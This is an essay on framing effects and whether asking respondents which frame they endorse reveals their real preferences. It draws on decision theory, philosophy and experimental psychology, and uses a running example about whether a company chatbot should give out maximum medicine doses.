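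*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* discusses a proposal for advanced AI systems to work out what people would want if their preferences developed in certain ways. To handle disagreement between different versions of a person, it suggests a parliament in which they vote and bargain, an idea borrowed from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A survey could similarly collect a respondent's answers under several orders and prompts and combine them. This would be fairer than relying on one display, but context would still influence the result, because someone would have to decide which displays to include and how much weight to give each.

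In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati argues that the difficulty lies with the person who does the comparing. Norlin's (1995) review divides her case into two arguments. The first is that a fully informed adviser may care about things that the actual person doesn't. A blunt person's adviser needs empathy to understand how her remarks hurt her friends, but if the blunt person has none, she may be unmoved by what the adviser recommends. The second is that there may be no neutral standpoint from which to compare very different lives. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to have, whereas choosing liquorice ice cream over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she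 had no personality left on which to base a preference.

Applied to frames, Rosati's argument would be that a story about a teenager changes the reader who then compares the stories. If it leaves her anxious and protective, she will judge the carer's complaint in that mood. If she reads about the carer first, she may be irritated by anything that sounds like nannying. This seems right, but it is the weakest of the three objections when applied to a survey. An adult can feel for both the teenager and the carer within a minute without becoming a different person. Norlin also points out that Rosati does not prove that an ideal adviser is impossible, and that her arguments count only against theories that require a person to know everything about her options. A theory that required only everything she is capable of knowing might avoid them. A survey requires far less than either, so it doesn't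 depend on an impossible judge. Its designer still has to explain why this small selection of information, in this form, should be decisive.

### Is there a context-free chooser underneath?

Economists have had a similar dispute about mistakes. When someone's behaviour departs from the theory of rational choice, many economists try to reconstruct what she would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly, and they treat the result as her real preference. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this preference purification in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that it assumes each person has an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell, and that removing the errors the shell introduces would reveal the agent's consistent preferences. They see no good reason to believe that such an agent exists.

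Their argument uses a cafeteria customer who takes whichever dessert is at the front of the counter, cake or fruit. They compare him with SuperReasoner, a version of him with perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. If the customer is making a mistake, it must be a failure in one of these. But he may know all about both desserts and simply feel more like cake when he sees it first, and SuperReasoner could have the same feelings. Nobody can work out by logic alone how much to want cake, so perfect reasoning wouldn't necessarily produce a preference that stays the same whatever the display.

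Sunstein and Sugden have argued over cases like this. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes one from Sunstein, in which an employee called Mary is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with limited cover, prefers it and doesn't want to switch. In a parallel world she starts with a more expensive and comprehensive plan and prefers that one. She needn't be misinformed in either world. The question of what would make her better off by her own judgement therefore has two answers.

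Asking people directly whether they want to be steered is better than guessing, but it is itself a kind of endorsement question. In his reply to Sugden, Sunstein notes that people generally approve of health-related nudges, which are ways of presenting choices that steer people without forbidding anything. He thinks they would probably also say that they want to be nudged themselves, and cites survey evidence that they do. Anyone who holds the context-effect view will want to know how far those answers depend on the wording and on which nudges the researchers mentioned.

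Full exposure seems to let the respondent purify her own preferences, with the advantage that the economist no longer has to guess which of her answers was the mistake. But it doesn't answer the main objection. Even if SuperReasoner reads both descriptions of the chatbot policy and understands them perfectly, he may feel more protective after one and more indignant after the other, and which feeling is stronger when he is asked to choose may still depend on how the descriptions are displayed.

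In his reply, *On the Econ Within* (2016), the philosopher Daniel Hausman denies that purification needs an inner agent. Saying what someone would prefer if she corrected certain mistakes does not imply that she already had that preference inside her. Purified preferences can be a useful account of what matters to people, and in particular useful evidence about what is good for them, without being a hidden part of anyone's mind. For example, we can sensibly ask which route a driver would have taken if he had known about the roadworks without assuming that he has a better informed agent inside him.

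Hausman seems right that the inner agent is optional. His reply also answers a puzzle that the philosopher David Enoch raised in 2005. *Against utilitarianism*, a blog post by the writer Gwern about Sobel's paper, quotes the puzzle at length. We make sure that a watch has a good battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, we would have no reason to prefer a charged battery to a flat one. Similarly, if an endorsement creates the preference, it is hard to see why a researcher should create it under good conditions. On Hausman's approach there is a reason, because preferences are evidence about a person's welfare, and evidence can be better or worse.

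But his reply works best where someone can name the mistake. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem about two pairs of bets, the mistake is a failure to add, and everyone who corrects it makes the same choice. In the chatbot case, a respondent may have made no identifiable mistake under either frame. Correcting her mistakes would then leave her preferring to withhold under one description and provide under the other, so she may have no purified preference to uncover.

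### Some contexts are better than others

The fact that every endorsement depends on some context is weak grounds for suspecting that no endorsement deserves special weight. Norlin compares theories of the good with the standard account of colour, on which a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. How a colour looks always depends on the light, but daylight is still better than a sodium street lamp for choosing paint.

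Hsee's later work is evidence against treating all displays as equal. In Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. When people saw the two sets together, the preference reversed. Even if the display shapes both valuations, the joint one is more reasonable, because the larger set gives seven more usable pieces to its owner, who can throw the broken ones away.

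People also don't construct preferences from nothing. Simon and colleagues found that when the shifts disappeared, people returned to the preferences they had expressed before the decision. So something in their outlook was steadier than the preferences they formed while deciding. Slovic, too, claims only that people often construct preferences, so a nurse could still have settled her view about doses years ago.

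A judgement can also be worth having even if it isn't free of error. *Against utilitarianism* says that much of Sobel's argument depends on the premise that the judge must be infallible, and suggests rejecting it. An ordinary person comparing two jobs is fallible and affected by her mood, but she is still wiser to compare them than to toss a coin. If showing respondents every frame makes them somewhat less likely to overlook what they care about, the flaws that remain aren't a reason to go back to showing only one.

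Defenders of the context-effect view can still insist that someone has to show that a given display is better, and in what respect. This is easy for the dinnerware, because the joint display shows that the larger set includes the smaller. In the chatbot case, a full display may remind the respondent of carers she had forgotten, which is like noticing the extra plates. But it also puts a warm verb beside a cold one, which gives her no information about the policy. An endorsement that depends on the reminder deserves more attention than one that depends on the contrast between the verbs, but we can't tell from her click which kind she gave.

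### Order, prompt and persistence

If people build their endorsements from cues on the screen, changing the cues should change the endorsements. The effect should be largest among frame-dependent respondents, whose answers have already changed with the description, and smallest among people who had thought about the issue before.

The order in which people see the frames could affect which one they endorse. Suppose some respondents would endorse the same frame in either order, and the rest endorse whichever frame they saw last. If 65% endorse "protecting users" when it comes last and only 35% do when it comes first, the second group is 30% of the sample. Averaging the two orders would give 50%, and a newspaper might report that the public is evenly split, although almost a third of respondents had only endorsed the last frame they read. The share whose answer depends on order could be higher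 than 30%, because people who endorse whichever frame they saw first would partly cancel out those who endorse the last.

If endorsement is another context effect, it should also depend on how the question is worded. A person with a settled view who names one answer when asked "Which of your two answers should decide the policy?" should name the other when asked "Which of your two answers should we set aside?" But on the context-effect view, the first question draws attention to each answer's merits and the second to its faults. Most people in one group could therefore choose an answer with striking merits and striking faults as the one to follow, while most people in a similar group choose it as the one to set aside. Adding a third description should also sometimes change how many people prefer "protecting users" to "restricting what adults may know", even if hardly anyone picks the third.

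If endorsements behave like the preference shifts that Simon and colleagues measured, many will also fade within a week, and some before the respondent has finished the questionnaire. They should have little influence on later decisions, such as whether she accepts a rule that keeps her from looking up her own medicine. A researcher who asks again has to change the layout and wait until the respondent has forgotten her first reply.

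Opposite results would be hard to reconcile with this view. If most people kept the same endorsement for months, across different orders, equivalent prompts and different lists, and accepted its unwelcome consequences, the cues on the screen could not be having much effect. A defender of the view could still say that respondents constructed the endorsement afresh each time from the same concerns. That might be true, but a company deciding what its chatbot should tell people would have little reason to care.

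## The case that a person may hold several frames without choosing

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Frame It Again* (2020) and *Rational Framing Effects* (2022) that a person can reasonably keep two frames that pull her in opposite directions, even when she knows they describe the same thing. Defenders of endorsement hope it will settle which of a respondent's two answers should count, and critics doubt that it can, but both treat a respondent who remains divided as a problem. If Bermúdez is right, the mistake may be asking her to pick one frame.

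### Agamemnon's preferences

One of Bermúdez's examples comes from Greek tragedy. The Greek fleet is waiting to sail to Troy, but the goddess Artemis will keep it in port unless its commander, Agamemnon, sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. He can think of the sacrifice as following Artemis's will or as murdering his daughter. If he refuses, he fails his ships and his people. On Bermúdez's account:

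1. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will (A) to failing his ships and people (B).
2. He prefers failing his ships and people (B) to murdering his daughter (C).
3. He knows that A and C are the same outcome under two frames.

The ranking A ≻ B ≻ C is consistent when it ranks three descriptions. But A and C describe the same outcome. If we call that outcome K, the ranking becomes K ≻ B and B ≻ K, so Agamemnon prefers the sacrifice to failing his people and also prefers failing his people to the sacrifice. Bermúdez calls these preferences quasi-cyclical because they form a cycle only if we treat the two descriptions as interchangeable. Ordinary cyclical preferences involve different outcomes, as when someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea.

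Unlike the students in the original disease experiment, Agamemnon already sees the conflict, so pointing out that A and C are the same won't help him.

The chatbot respondent can be in the same position after seeing every version. She prefers protecting users to giving out the dose, and she prefers giving out the dose to restricting what adults may know. She also understands that restricting what adults may know is how the company would protect users. In the earlier notation, c(P) is still to withhold and c(R) is still to provide.

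### Why keep both?

Bermúdez argues that a person may hold several frames because each makes different values salient. When Agamemnon thinks of sacrificing his daughter as following Artemis's will, he sees his duties as a commander and a worshipper. When he thinks of it as murder, he sees what he owes his daughter. Both sets of duties are real, and he would overlook one set if he used only one frame. A complex decision may therefore need several frames.

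McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) write in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that Bermúdez thinks rational choice in such conflicts requires perspectival flexibility. A person with this skill can take up each point of view, frame the problem from there, and think critically about what the views share and where they differ. Some framing effects might then be a sign of the skill, since a respondent who feels protective when she pictures the teenager and indignant when she pictures the carer has at least understood both of them.

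This is a good argument for looking through both frames before deciding, but less clearly one for ending up with two opposed preferences. A judge can see the strength of each side's case in turn without first preferring to convict and then preferring to acquit. Bermúdez must also claim that what a person grasps through each frame may be strong enough to amount to a preference, and that she may have no principle for combining the two. That seems plausible for Agamemnon, but many survey respondents may not have finished thinking.

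The argument also covers only some framing effects. Bermúdez applies it to self-control, fairness and cooperation, and McKenzie and colleagues note that he doesn't use it to explain simple choices between a sure thing and a gamble. They did write a similar argument about the disease problem for participants in an experiment to read. According to this argument, one description may bring out the goal of making sure some people survive, and the other the goal of giving everyone a chance. Still, Bermúdez's kind of argument is more convincing for emphasis frames, which openly appeal to different values.

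### The outcome without its frames

The commentaries published alongside *Rational Framing Effects* include a fundamental objection to its theory. If Agamemnon knows that A and C are identical, he can think about the outcome apart from either frame, as "Iphigenia dies and the fleet sails" (K). He can then compare K with the alternative, B, and must either prefer it, disprefer it or do neither. If he insists on both K ≻ B and B ≻ K, his preferences are simply cyclical, and calling them "quasi-cyclical" makes no difference.

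Decision theorists distrust cyclical preferences because someone who has them may pay to end up where they started. Suppose our respondent pays a dollar to switch the chatbot from providing the dose to "protecting users". A lobbyist then reminds her that she has restricted what adults may know, and she pays another dollar to switch it back, which leaves her two dollars poorer with the chatbot doing what it did before.

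Bermúdez responds that knowing two frames describe the same outcome doesn't give a person a frame-free way of valuing it. People can refer to the outcome neutrally, but their reasons and emotions depend on how it is described. "Iphigenia dies and the fleet sails" leaves out that her father kills her and that a goddess demanded it. If Agamemnon adds those facts, he has to describe them in some way, and the conflict returns. So he can accept that A and C are the same outcome and still be unable to substitute one for the other in his preferences.

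The response works well as psychology. As Velleman's objection implies, even "the chatbot's replies will omit maximum doses" is a frame, and its rather bureaucratic wording may hide both the teenager and the carer. But the critics need only the fact that Agamemnon chooses an outcome, not a description of it, and that Iphigenia dies however he thinks about it. They don't need a neutral wording that captures everything. Bermúdez explains why Agamemnon's attitudes may stay divided, but doesn't show that two opposed preferences are a reasonable basis for acting.

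### Having no overall preference

We could keep much of Bermúdez's idea without accepting a circle by saying that the respondent has two partial rankings, one for each set of values, and no overall ranking of the two policies. Standard decision theory rules this out with the completeness axiom, which requires a person either to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. McKenzie and colleagues argue that completeness isn't a convincing requirement of reason. It implies, for example, that there is an exact price at which a person stops being willing to buy a hat, when she may only know that the hat is worth somewhere between $10 and $20 to her.

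They distinguish two sources of incompleteness, one of which is imprecise values. In an example adapted from their numbers, the respondent scores chatbot policies on safety and on access to information, and thinks a point of safety is worth somewhere between two and three points of access.

| Policy | Safety | Access | Total if safety counts double | Total if safety counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
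| X | 5 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Y | 4 | 6 | 14 | 18 |
| Z | 4 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 19.5 |

She prefers X to Y whatever weight in her range she gives safety. But she prefers X to Z if she counts safety triple, and Z to X if she counts it double, so her values don't rank X against Z. If "protecting users" nudges her towards triple and "restricting what adults may know" nudges her towards double, she will choose X after the first description and Z after the second, and neither choice will go against anything she values.

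Having no preference differs from being indifferent. If she were exactly indifferent between X and Z, any small improvement to Z would make her prefer it. Raising Z's access score to 7.6 doesn't do that, because X still scores higher, 20 to 19.6, when safety counts triple. A researcher could use this test to interpret a tie. If a respondent can't choose between withholding and providing, and still can't when the company adds a pharmacist's phone number to the replies that give doses, she probably isn't indifferent.

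The other source is a conflict between values. McKenzie and colleagues take their example from Jean-Paul Sartre, who wrote about a student torn between leaving the country to fight the Nazis and staying home to support his mother. The student accepts both duties and has no principle that ranks them. Asking him which description of his situation he endorses would be misguided, since he is torn because he endorses both.

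This account is easier to defend than quasi-cyclical preferences, because a person who has no overall ranking doesn't have to prefer anything to itself. But when someone makes several choices, two decisions that are each reasonable can be bad in combination, as happened with Tversky and Kahneman's two pairs of bets. A company that withheld doses in odd weeks and provided them in even weeks, depending on who had written the latest survey, would frustrate the carer half the time and hardly protect the teenager, who could wait a week. People who lack a preference may therefore still have a good reason to stick to one policy.

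### When the wording is itself a clue

People may also respond differently to two descriptions without having divided values. Outside experiments, a speaker chooses the words, and listeners can learn something from that choice. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that logically equivalent frames should produce the same answer only if they are also information equivalent, meaning that listeners can infer nothing relevant to their decision from which frame the speaker used.

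A cup of water shows the difference. A four-ounce cup holding two ounces is both half full and half empty, but people are more likely to call it half empty if it was full before. In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one. The experimenter asked some of them to put "a half-empty cup" at the edge of the table and others to put "a half-full cup" there. Participants were more likely to choose the cup that had started full when asked for a half-empty cup.

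Wording can also reveal a speaker's opinion. An earlier study found that people playing research supervisors gave more money to a team with 30 successes in 50 projects than to one with 20 failures in 50. Sher and McKenzie studied the speaker's side of this exchange by describing either a very impressive or a very unimpressive team to participants, who then had to report its record to a manager. Participants were more likely to mention successes when the team was impressive. A manager who hears about successes therefore has some reason, beyond the number itself, to think well of the team.

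The best evidence that such inferences can produce a framing effect comes from a 2017 study by Leong and colleagues, which McKenzie and colleagues describe. As usual, people valued a basketball player more when told he "made 40% of shots" than when told he "missed 60%". A second group read one of these descriptions and guessed how well a typical player shoots, and those who read "made" tended to guess lower. A third group read both percentages, so the player was not framed for them, and also saw one of these guesses. They valued the player more when the guess came from someone who had read "made". In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to guess, showed a much smaller framing effect, though they were no less susceptible than others to framing in a medical example.

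This account has its own limits. McKenzie and colleagues say nobody has established that leaked information explains the effect in the disease problem. A speaker who talks about lives saved does so for both programmes, so it isn't clear why that wording should hint that the certain programme is better. The account is strong for percentages, though. Beef that a shop calls "75% lean" is another example, since listeners may infer that beef is typically less lean than that (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

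### What happens when one researcher shows every wording

Full exposure changes the information a patient has, as an invented example shows. Suppose a new treatment is equally likely to be better or worse than the usual one. Doctors quote its survival rate 80% of the time if it is better and 50% of the time if it is worse. Otherwise they quote its death rate. A patient who hears the survival rate should put the chance that the treatment is better at about 62%, because 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62. A patient who hears the death rate should put it at about 29%, because 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29. Both patients have reasoned well, even though they reacted differently to equivalent wordings.

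Now a researcher shows everyone both wordings, whether the treatment is better or worse. The patient learns nothing from being shown the survival rate, so her estimate should return to 50%. Randomly assigning each participant a single wording also removes the information, but participants who don't know about the random assignment may reasonably treat the wording as a clue. Showing them both wordings makes it much easier for them to see that it isn't one.

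A respondent who gives different answers at first and the same answer once she has seen every version may therefore never have been biased, even if she seems to have noticed a bias and corrected it. Perhaps she was sensibly using the wording as evidence about the treatment, and the researcher took that evidence away by showing her every version. If so, it would be odd to ask her which wording she "stands behind". Her final answer is right for the survey but could be wrong for the hospital, where a doctor will choose the words.

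In the chatbot case, too, a respondent learns something from who uses each phrase. If the company itself speaks of "protecting users", she learns that the company is comfortable with the policy. If a doctors' association she trusts speaks of "restricting what adults may know", she learns that people with relevant knowledge object. When a researcher prints the two phrases side by side without their speakers, the respondent loses her reason for taking one more seriously.

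The display gives her new clues instead. McKenzie and colleagues point out that procedures and lists of options can also leak information. By showing her these two descriptions and asking her to pick one, the researcher suggests that they are the main ones worth considering and that a sensible person could choose between them.

### What a forced choice does to the answers

That last suggestion matters most for people who hold both frames. Suppose that 25 out of 100 respondents endorse only "protecting users", 15 endorse only "restricting what adults may know" and 60 endorse both. If the prompt allows only one answer, the 60 have to choose. If two-thirds of them pick "protecting users" because it came last, it wins by 65 to 35. If the order is reversed and two-thirds pick "restricting what adults may know", "protecting users" loses by 45 to 55. Either way the survey would show a majority,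 although most respondents didn't favour one frame over the other.

A dispute about self-driving cars shows that the answer options can matter this much in practice. Participants in the Moral Machine, a very large online experiment, decided whom a car should kill when it couldn't save everyone. They had to choose one of two outcomes, and the results suggested, for example, that people wanted cars to favour the young over the old. Bigman and Gray, in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked instead whether cars should kill children to save elderly people, kill elderly people to save children, or treat their lives equally. They asked similar questions about other groups, and equal treatment was the most common answer to all eight questions except whether to save more people or fewer.

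Bigman and Gray conclude that the Moral Machine's forced-choice format produced the apparent preference for inequality. But they also asked about general policies, while the Moral Machine showed particular crashes, so the lack of an equal-treatment option may not explain the whole gap. And "treat them equally" doesn't tell the car which way to steer. Still, a researcher who had seen only the forced choices would not have known how many people rejected the comparison itself.

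An endorsement prompt could offer similar ways out.

| Answer | What it could show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One frame, when the prompt allows nothing else | A firm judgement, a slight leaning or a guess | Which of these it was |
| "Both" | Each frame brings out something that matters to her | Whether she ranks the policies, and how |
| "Neither" | She finds both frames slanted, or has a better one | What her own frame is |
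| "It depends" | Her view varies with the circumstances | Which circumstances |
| "These should be treated alike" | She thinks the description shouldn't change her answer | Which of her two answers should give way |

The answer "both" comes closest to what Bermúdez has in mind, but a respondent who gives it may not have conflicting preferences. She may think that the two phrases are equally accurate, or that safety and freedom both matter but safety clearly matters more here. In the second case, she holds both frames and has a complete preference about the policy. The researcher has to ask separately whether she would withhold the information, would provide it, or can't rank the two options.

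In the earlier notation, a forced choice makes e equal to either P or R. If "both" is allowed, e can be the pair {P, R}. The pair still gives a single policy answer when c(P) and c(R) are the same. When they differ, c(e) has no single value, and a researcher who wants to report one has to base it on something other than e.

A respondent who answers "neither" may have the third ordering from the earlier table, which puts providing the information to verified adults first. A forced choice would record her as supporting a frame she rejects. Researchers can learn what she would prefer instead only by asking an open question.

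"It depends" can be the most informative answer, even if it looks evasive. The researcher can interpret it by asking what it depends on. If the respondent would withhold the dose from a 14-year-old but give it to a nurse, she has a clear preference about a more detailed policy than the one in the question. If her answer depends on whether she is thinking about safety or freedom, it is much closer to "both".

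Researchers have asked people who showed framing effects whether the two versions should be treated alike. Someone who says they "should be treated alike" rejects the idea that she may reasonably answer one way under P and another under R. On its own, this reply commits her to changing one of her choices but doesn't determine which. She can also consistently reply "both", because she can think that each frame brings out something important and that she owes the company one answer. A prompt that makes her choose between these two replies would create a new forced choice.

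Offering "both" and "it depends" as options carries a risk, since people can easily tick them without thinking. A lazy respondent could then give the same answer as one who is as torn as Sartre's student. Asking people who answer "both" what they would lose by giving up either frame should separate many of them, because the torn respondent can mention the teenager and the carer, while the lazy one will probably have little to say.

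The chatbot will either give the dose or not, so the company has good reason to ask people which policy they would accept. But it doesn't need to make them give up a frame, because it can withhold the information and still admit that it is restricting what adults may know. If most people can't rank the two policies, the company will have to decide on other grounds, such as medical evidence about overdoses, and it shouldn't claim that the public chose the policy.

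## Whether seeing every frame removes the influence of the first

Suppose the chatbot respondent reads "protecting users" first and "restricting what adults may know" a minute later. If seeing both descriptions corrects oversights, as the case for endorsement assumes, the order should soon stop mattering. If she builds her answers from whatever is on the screen, the first description may still affect how she reads the second. If she can reasonably hold both frames, she may keep giving a different answer to each. Psychologists have often tested what happens when the same person sees more than one frame, but most of their experiments use equivalence frames and very few ask for anything like an endorsement, so they are only indirect evidence about the chatbot case.

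### Should both versions get the same answer?

In *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, Frisch (1989) gave 31 psychology students nine pairs of problems on a computer, never putting the two versions of a problem next to each other. In eight of the nine pairs, the average answers differed between versions more than chance would explain. In the disease problem, students rated their choice from 1 (definitely the sure programme) to 10 (definitely the gamble). Their average was 4.4 when they read about lives saved and 6.4 when they read about deaths.

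Frisch then showed the students both versions together and asked whether the two situations should be treated the same way or differently. The table gives four of the pairs.

| Problem | What changed between versions | Answered differently | Said the versions should be treated differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Lives saved or deaths | 65% | 10% |
| Late appetiser | The waiter forgot the order, or the kitchen was busy | 80% | 36% |
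| Old wine | The price to sell your own bottle, or to buy one | 77% | 80% |
| Petrol | A surcharge for credit, or a discount for cash | 23% | 0% |

Frisch calls the disease result a "true framing effect" because most students answered the versions differently but thought they shouldn't. At least 55% of the sample must have been in this position, since 65% gave different answers and only 10% defended doing so. Frisch uses "pseudo framing effect" for cases like the wine one, where most students thought that owning the bottle was a good reason to name a different price. A psychologist who calls these students inconsistent may be wrong.

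So people can compare two versions and judge that their answers should match. This gives some support to the idea that seeing every version lets people assess their preferences as well as express them. But the 65% is probably too high. A slightly careless student can easily give two different ratings on a ten-point scale, and 23% of students did so in the petrol problem, where the wording made no difference on average.

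### Insight or loyalty?

Fewer people contradict themselves when they have to choose one option outright. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) gave 292 Princeton students both versions of the disease problem in random order. The students did about 50 minutes of other tasks between the versions, and the programmes had new names the second time. Of these students, 72% made the same choice both times. According to LeBoeuf and Shafir, Frisch found a similar share in a 1993 study. The Princeton students also voted twice between two political candidates, with a different candidate representing the status quo each time, and 62% voted the same way both times.

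LeBoeuf and Shafir also measured the students' need for cognition, or how much a person tends to engage in and enjoy thinking. In the disease problem, 79% of the keener thinkers were consistent, compared with 65% of the others. With the candidates, the figures were 68% and 56%. In the students' first answers, 25% of those who read about lives saved chose the gamble, compared with 57% of those who read about deaths. The keener thinkers were no less affected by this first frame than the others, so their greater consistency is less encouraging for full exposure than it looks.

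After such a start, a student could have become consistent in two ways. She might have recognised the second version as the same problem in different words, thought about what she really preferred, and found that it was what she had chosen before. Or she might have remembered choosing the sure programme and chosen it again to avoid contradicting herself. LeBoeuf and Shafir lean towards the second explanation and describe the consistency of the keen thinkers as "an artifact of sorts".

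On the first version, the students who read about deaths chose the gamble 32 percentage points more often than the others. That gap would have remained on the second version if everybody had kept their first answer, and closed if the first wording had no influence on anybody's second choice. 28% of students changed their choice, three-quarters of them in the direction of the new wording. These percentages imply that each group moved roughly 14 points towards the other on average, which reduced the gap to about 4 points.

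That seems to favour insight, but the gap could also close without insight. Suppose the first wording swayed about a third of the students. If half of them kept their choice and the new wording swayed the other half back, the gap between the two groups would close.

The comparison between keen and less keen thinkers is more informative. LeBoeuf and Shafir found no sign that the two groups differed in how strongly the first wording affected them or in which direction they changed their answers. If we assume they were equal in both, the same arithmetic leaves a gap of about 11 points among the keen thinkers and almost none among the rest. So it was mainly the more consistent students whose second answers still depended on which version they had read first, as loyalty predicts. But with only about 70 keen thinkers in each order, the 11-point gap could easily be chance.

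Memory also seems to matter. LeBoeuf and Shafir describe a 2002 study by Levin and colleagues in which people saw the versions a week apart, and keen thinkers were no more consistent than anyone else. Loyalty to the first answer depends on remembering it, so it should weaken after a week. But insight may also depend on noticing that the two problems are the same, so this result doesn't settle the matter either.

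Making people think harder about the first frame has not reliably removed its influence. LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 365 other students one version of up to seven problems and asked half of them to explain their choices. Of 28 statistical tests for an influence of explaining or need for cognition on the framing effects, only one was significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one expected. When students chose between surgery and radiation for cancer, only those who explained their choice showed a clear framing effect. An earlier experiment by Sieck and Yates did weaken the effect by making people contemplate a problem for 50 minutes before choosing, but choices in the disease problem still differed by 18 points between the two wordings.

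Thinking hard about one description may just produce better reasons for the answer it suggests. A respondent who writes a paragraph about why the chatbot should protect users will probably not think of the carer on her own.

### Both versions on one page

Students who read the two versions 50 minutes apart are not really looking at both. In the 2021 conference poster *Framing, Fast and Slow*, Lawson, Larrick and colleagues came closer to full exposure. They gave 1,846 people both versions of 12 problems over two sessions at least a day apart. Some participants read one version of every problem in each session. Others read both versions together, for half the problems in each session. People who read the versions together were more consistent. Participants who were made to answer slowly were no more consistent than those who answered at their own pace.

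A separate study gave people choices between a sure option and a gamble, and varied which version of the choice came first on the page. When the version about gains came first, more people chose the sure option under both versions. Lawson and colleagues conclude that people anchor on the first frame they read, using it as a starting point and fitting their second answer to it. Reading both versions together therefore made people's answers consistent, but the first version still influenced them.

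This is a problem for the endorsement procedure, which is meant for respondents whose answers change with the frame. Suppose the chatbot respondent anchors on "protecting users" and chooses withholding both times. She no longer looks frame-dependent, so the researcher will count her preference as settled and may not ask which frame she endorses. If she had read the other description first, she might have chosen providing both times and looked just as settled. Goldin and Reck's method would also misclassify her.

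However, a smaller experiment doesn't show the same anchoring. In *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, Lambdin and Shaffer (2009) gave both versions of the disease problem in random order to 89 students at Wichita State University, half of whom saw both on a single page. Across all answers, 62% chose the sure programme when reading about lives saved and 34% when reading about deaths. They also report the first answers separately, so we can subtract these from the totals to get the second answers. The table shows the share who chose the sure programme.

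| Group | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved, then deaths | 76% | 40% |
| Deaths, then lives saved | 27% | 48% |

Many students clearly followed the new wording. If the first version had anchored them, the group in the top row should have kept choosing the sure programme more often than the other group, but it ended up choosing it slightly less often. The eight-point difference is well within chance for groups of about 45, but the results show no sign of a lasting influence from the first frame.

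It isn't clear why the two experiments differ, but anchoring may mostly happen when both versions are on the same page, as in the study by Lawson and colleagues. Lambdin and Shaffer found no significant difference between students who read the versions on one page and those who read them on two, but their sample was only large enough to reliably detect differences of about 20 points or more. The poster's evidence deserves more weight for full exposure, which also puts the versions together, but I would not expect the same pattern for every topic or layout.

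Another of Lambdin and Shaffer's problems had a right answer. Students chose between two lotteries where they would draw a marble from a jar and win or lose money depending on its colour. In one version, they could compare the lotteries colour by colour and see that one was never worse and sometimes better, and 96% chose it. The other version described the same lotteries but merged the colours that led to the same result. This made the better lottery look worse, and 33% chose it.

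Seeing the clear version first didn't help students avoid a plain mistake in the merged version. Of the 45 who had already worked through the clear version, 12 (27%) chose the better lottery in the merged one, compared with 17 of the 44 (39%) who began with the merged version. Students apparently didn't notice that the two versions described the same lotteries. An endorsement prompt would at least point this out, but a researcher can't assume that people have compared two descriptions just because they have read both.

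### Do respondents notice what the researcher is testing?

Aczel and colleagues tested whether people contradict themselves only because researchers hide the link between the versions. In three experiments, they found framing effects even without filler questions or delays, and no convincing evidence that hiding the link makes the test more sensitive. They suggest that readers may not see the two versions as identical, in which case a change of answer is poor evidence of incoherence. This explanation fits Sher and McKenzie's work on what listeners infer from a speaker's wording, but it fits Frisch's students less well, since nearly all of them said that the two disease problems should be treated the same way.

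The opposite worry is that people notice too much and give the answers they think the researcher wants. Lambdin and Shaffer asked 72 other students to guess the purpose of three experiments in which each person sees both versions. They marked generously, counting "If rewording the question makes a difference in the choice" as correct. For the disease problem, 32% guessed correctly, and for the lotteries only 3% did. These demand effects are therefore unlikely to explain much of what people do in experiments like these.

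That does little to support the endorsement procedure, because the procedure makes the researcher's interest in wording obvious. A respondent may still not know which answer the researcher hopes for, but she may suspect that changing her mind between descriptions looks foolish, and that could be enough to make her stick to her first answer.

The third experiment, about a custody case, bears on an earlier prediction. The psychologist Eldar Shafir found in 1993 that people tend to pick a parent with striking strengths and weaknesses over an average one, both when asked who should get custody and when asked who should be denied it. By the same reasoning, a respondent might pick the same policy answer whether a researcher asks which one should count or which one to set aside. But Lambdin and Shaffer didn't find the pattern. In their sample of 89, 74% awarded custody to the average parent and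 only 24% denied it to that parent, so the answers to the two questions were almost perfectly consistent. The first answers alone gave nearly the same figures, so the students weren't just making their second answers match their first. This makes the prediction about endorsement prompts less secure, though one small study can't overturn the original finding.

Framing can affect moral judgements as well as choices about imaginary diseases or marbles. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, point out that earlier experiments on moral framing compared different groups of people, which isn't enough to estimate how far framing affects moral judgements. They tested four types of moral framing effect on the same people and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. Other moral judgements may still be reliable.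 Whether a company may keep medical information from adults is partly a moral question, but a researcher shouldn't assume that this protects people's answers from the wording.

### Frames that linger

A second frame can change someone's mind and still have less effect than it would have had on its own. Alison Ledgerwood and Amber Boydstun compared this to a puzzle in which people who think of a box as a container for drawing pins are slow to see that it could also be a shelf for a candle. In 2014 they reported experiments on possible losses, such as deaths from a disease, in which people's attitudes changed less when a description switched from negative to positive than the reverse.

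Sparks and Ledgerwood (2017), in *When Good Is Stickier Than Bad*, asked whether the same holds for possible gains. They told 204 people online about a new course of mental exercises, designed either to prevent memory loss or to enhance memory, depending on the group. Half of each group read that the course succeeded 60% of the time and rated it. They then read "additional information", which was only that it failed 40% of the time, and rated it again. The other half read the failure rate first.

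When the exercises were supposed to prevent memory loss, ratings changed less if the failure rate came first. When they were supposed to enhance memory, ratings changed less if the success rate came first.

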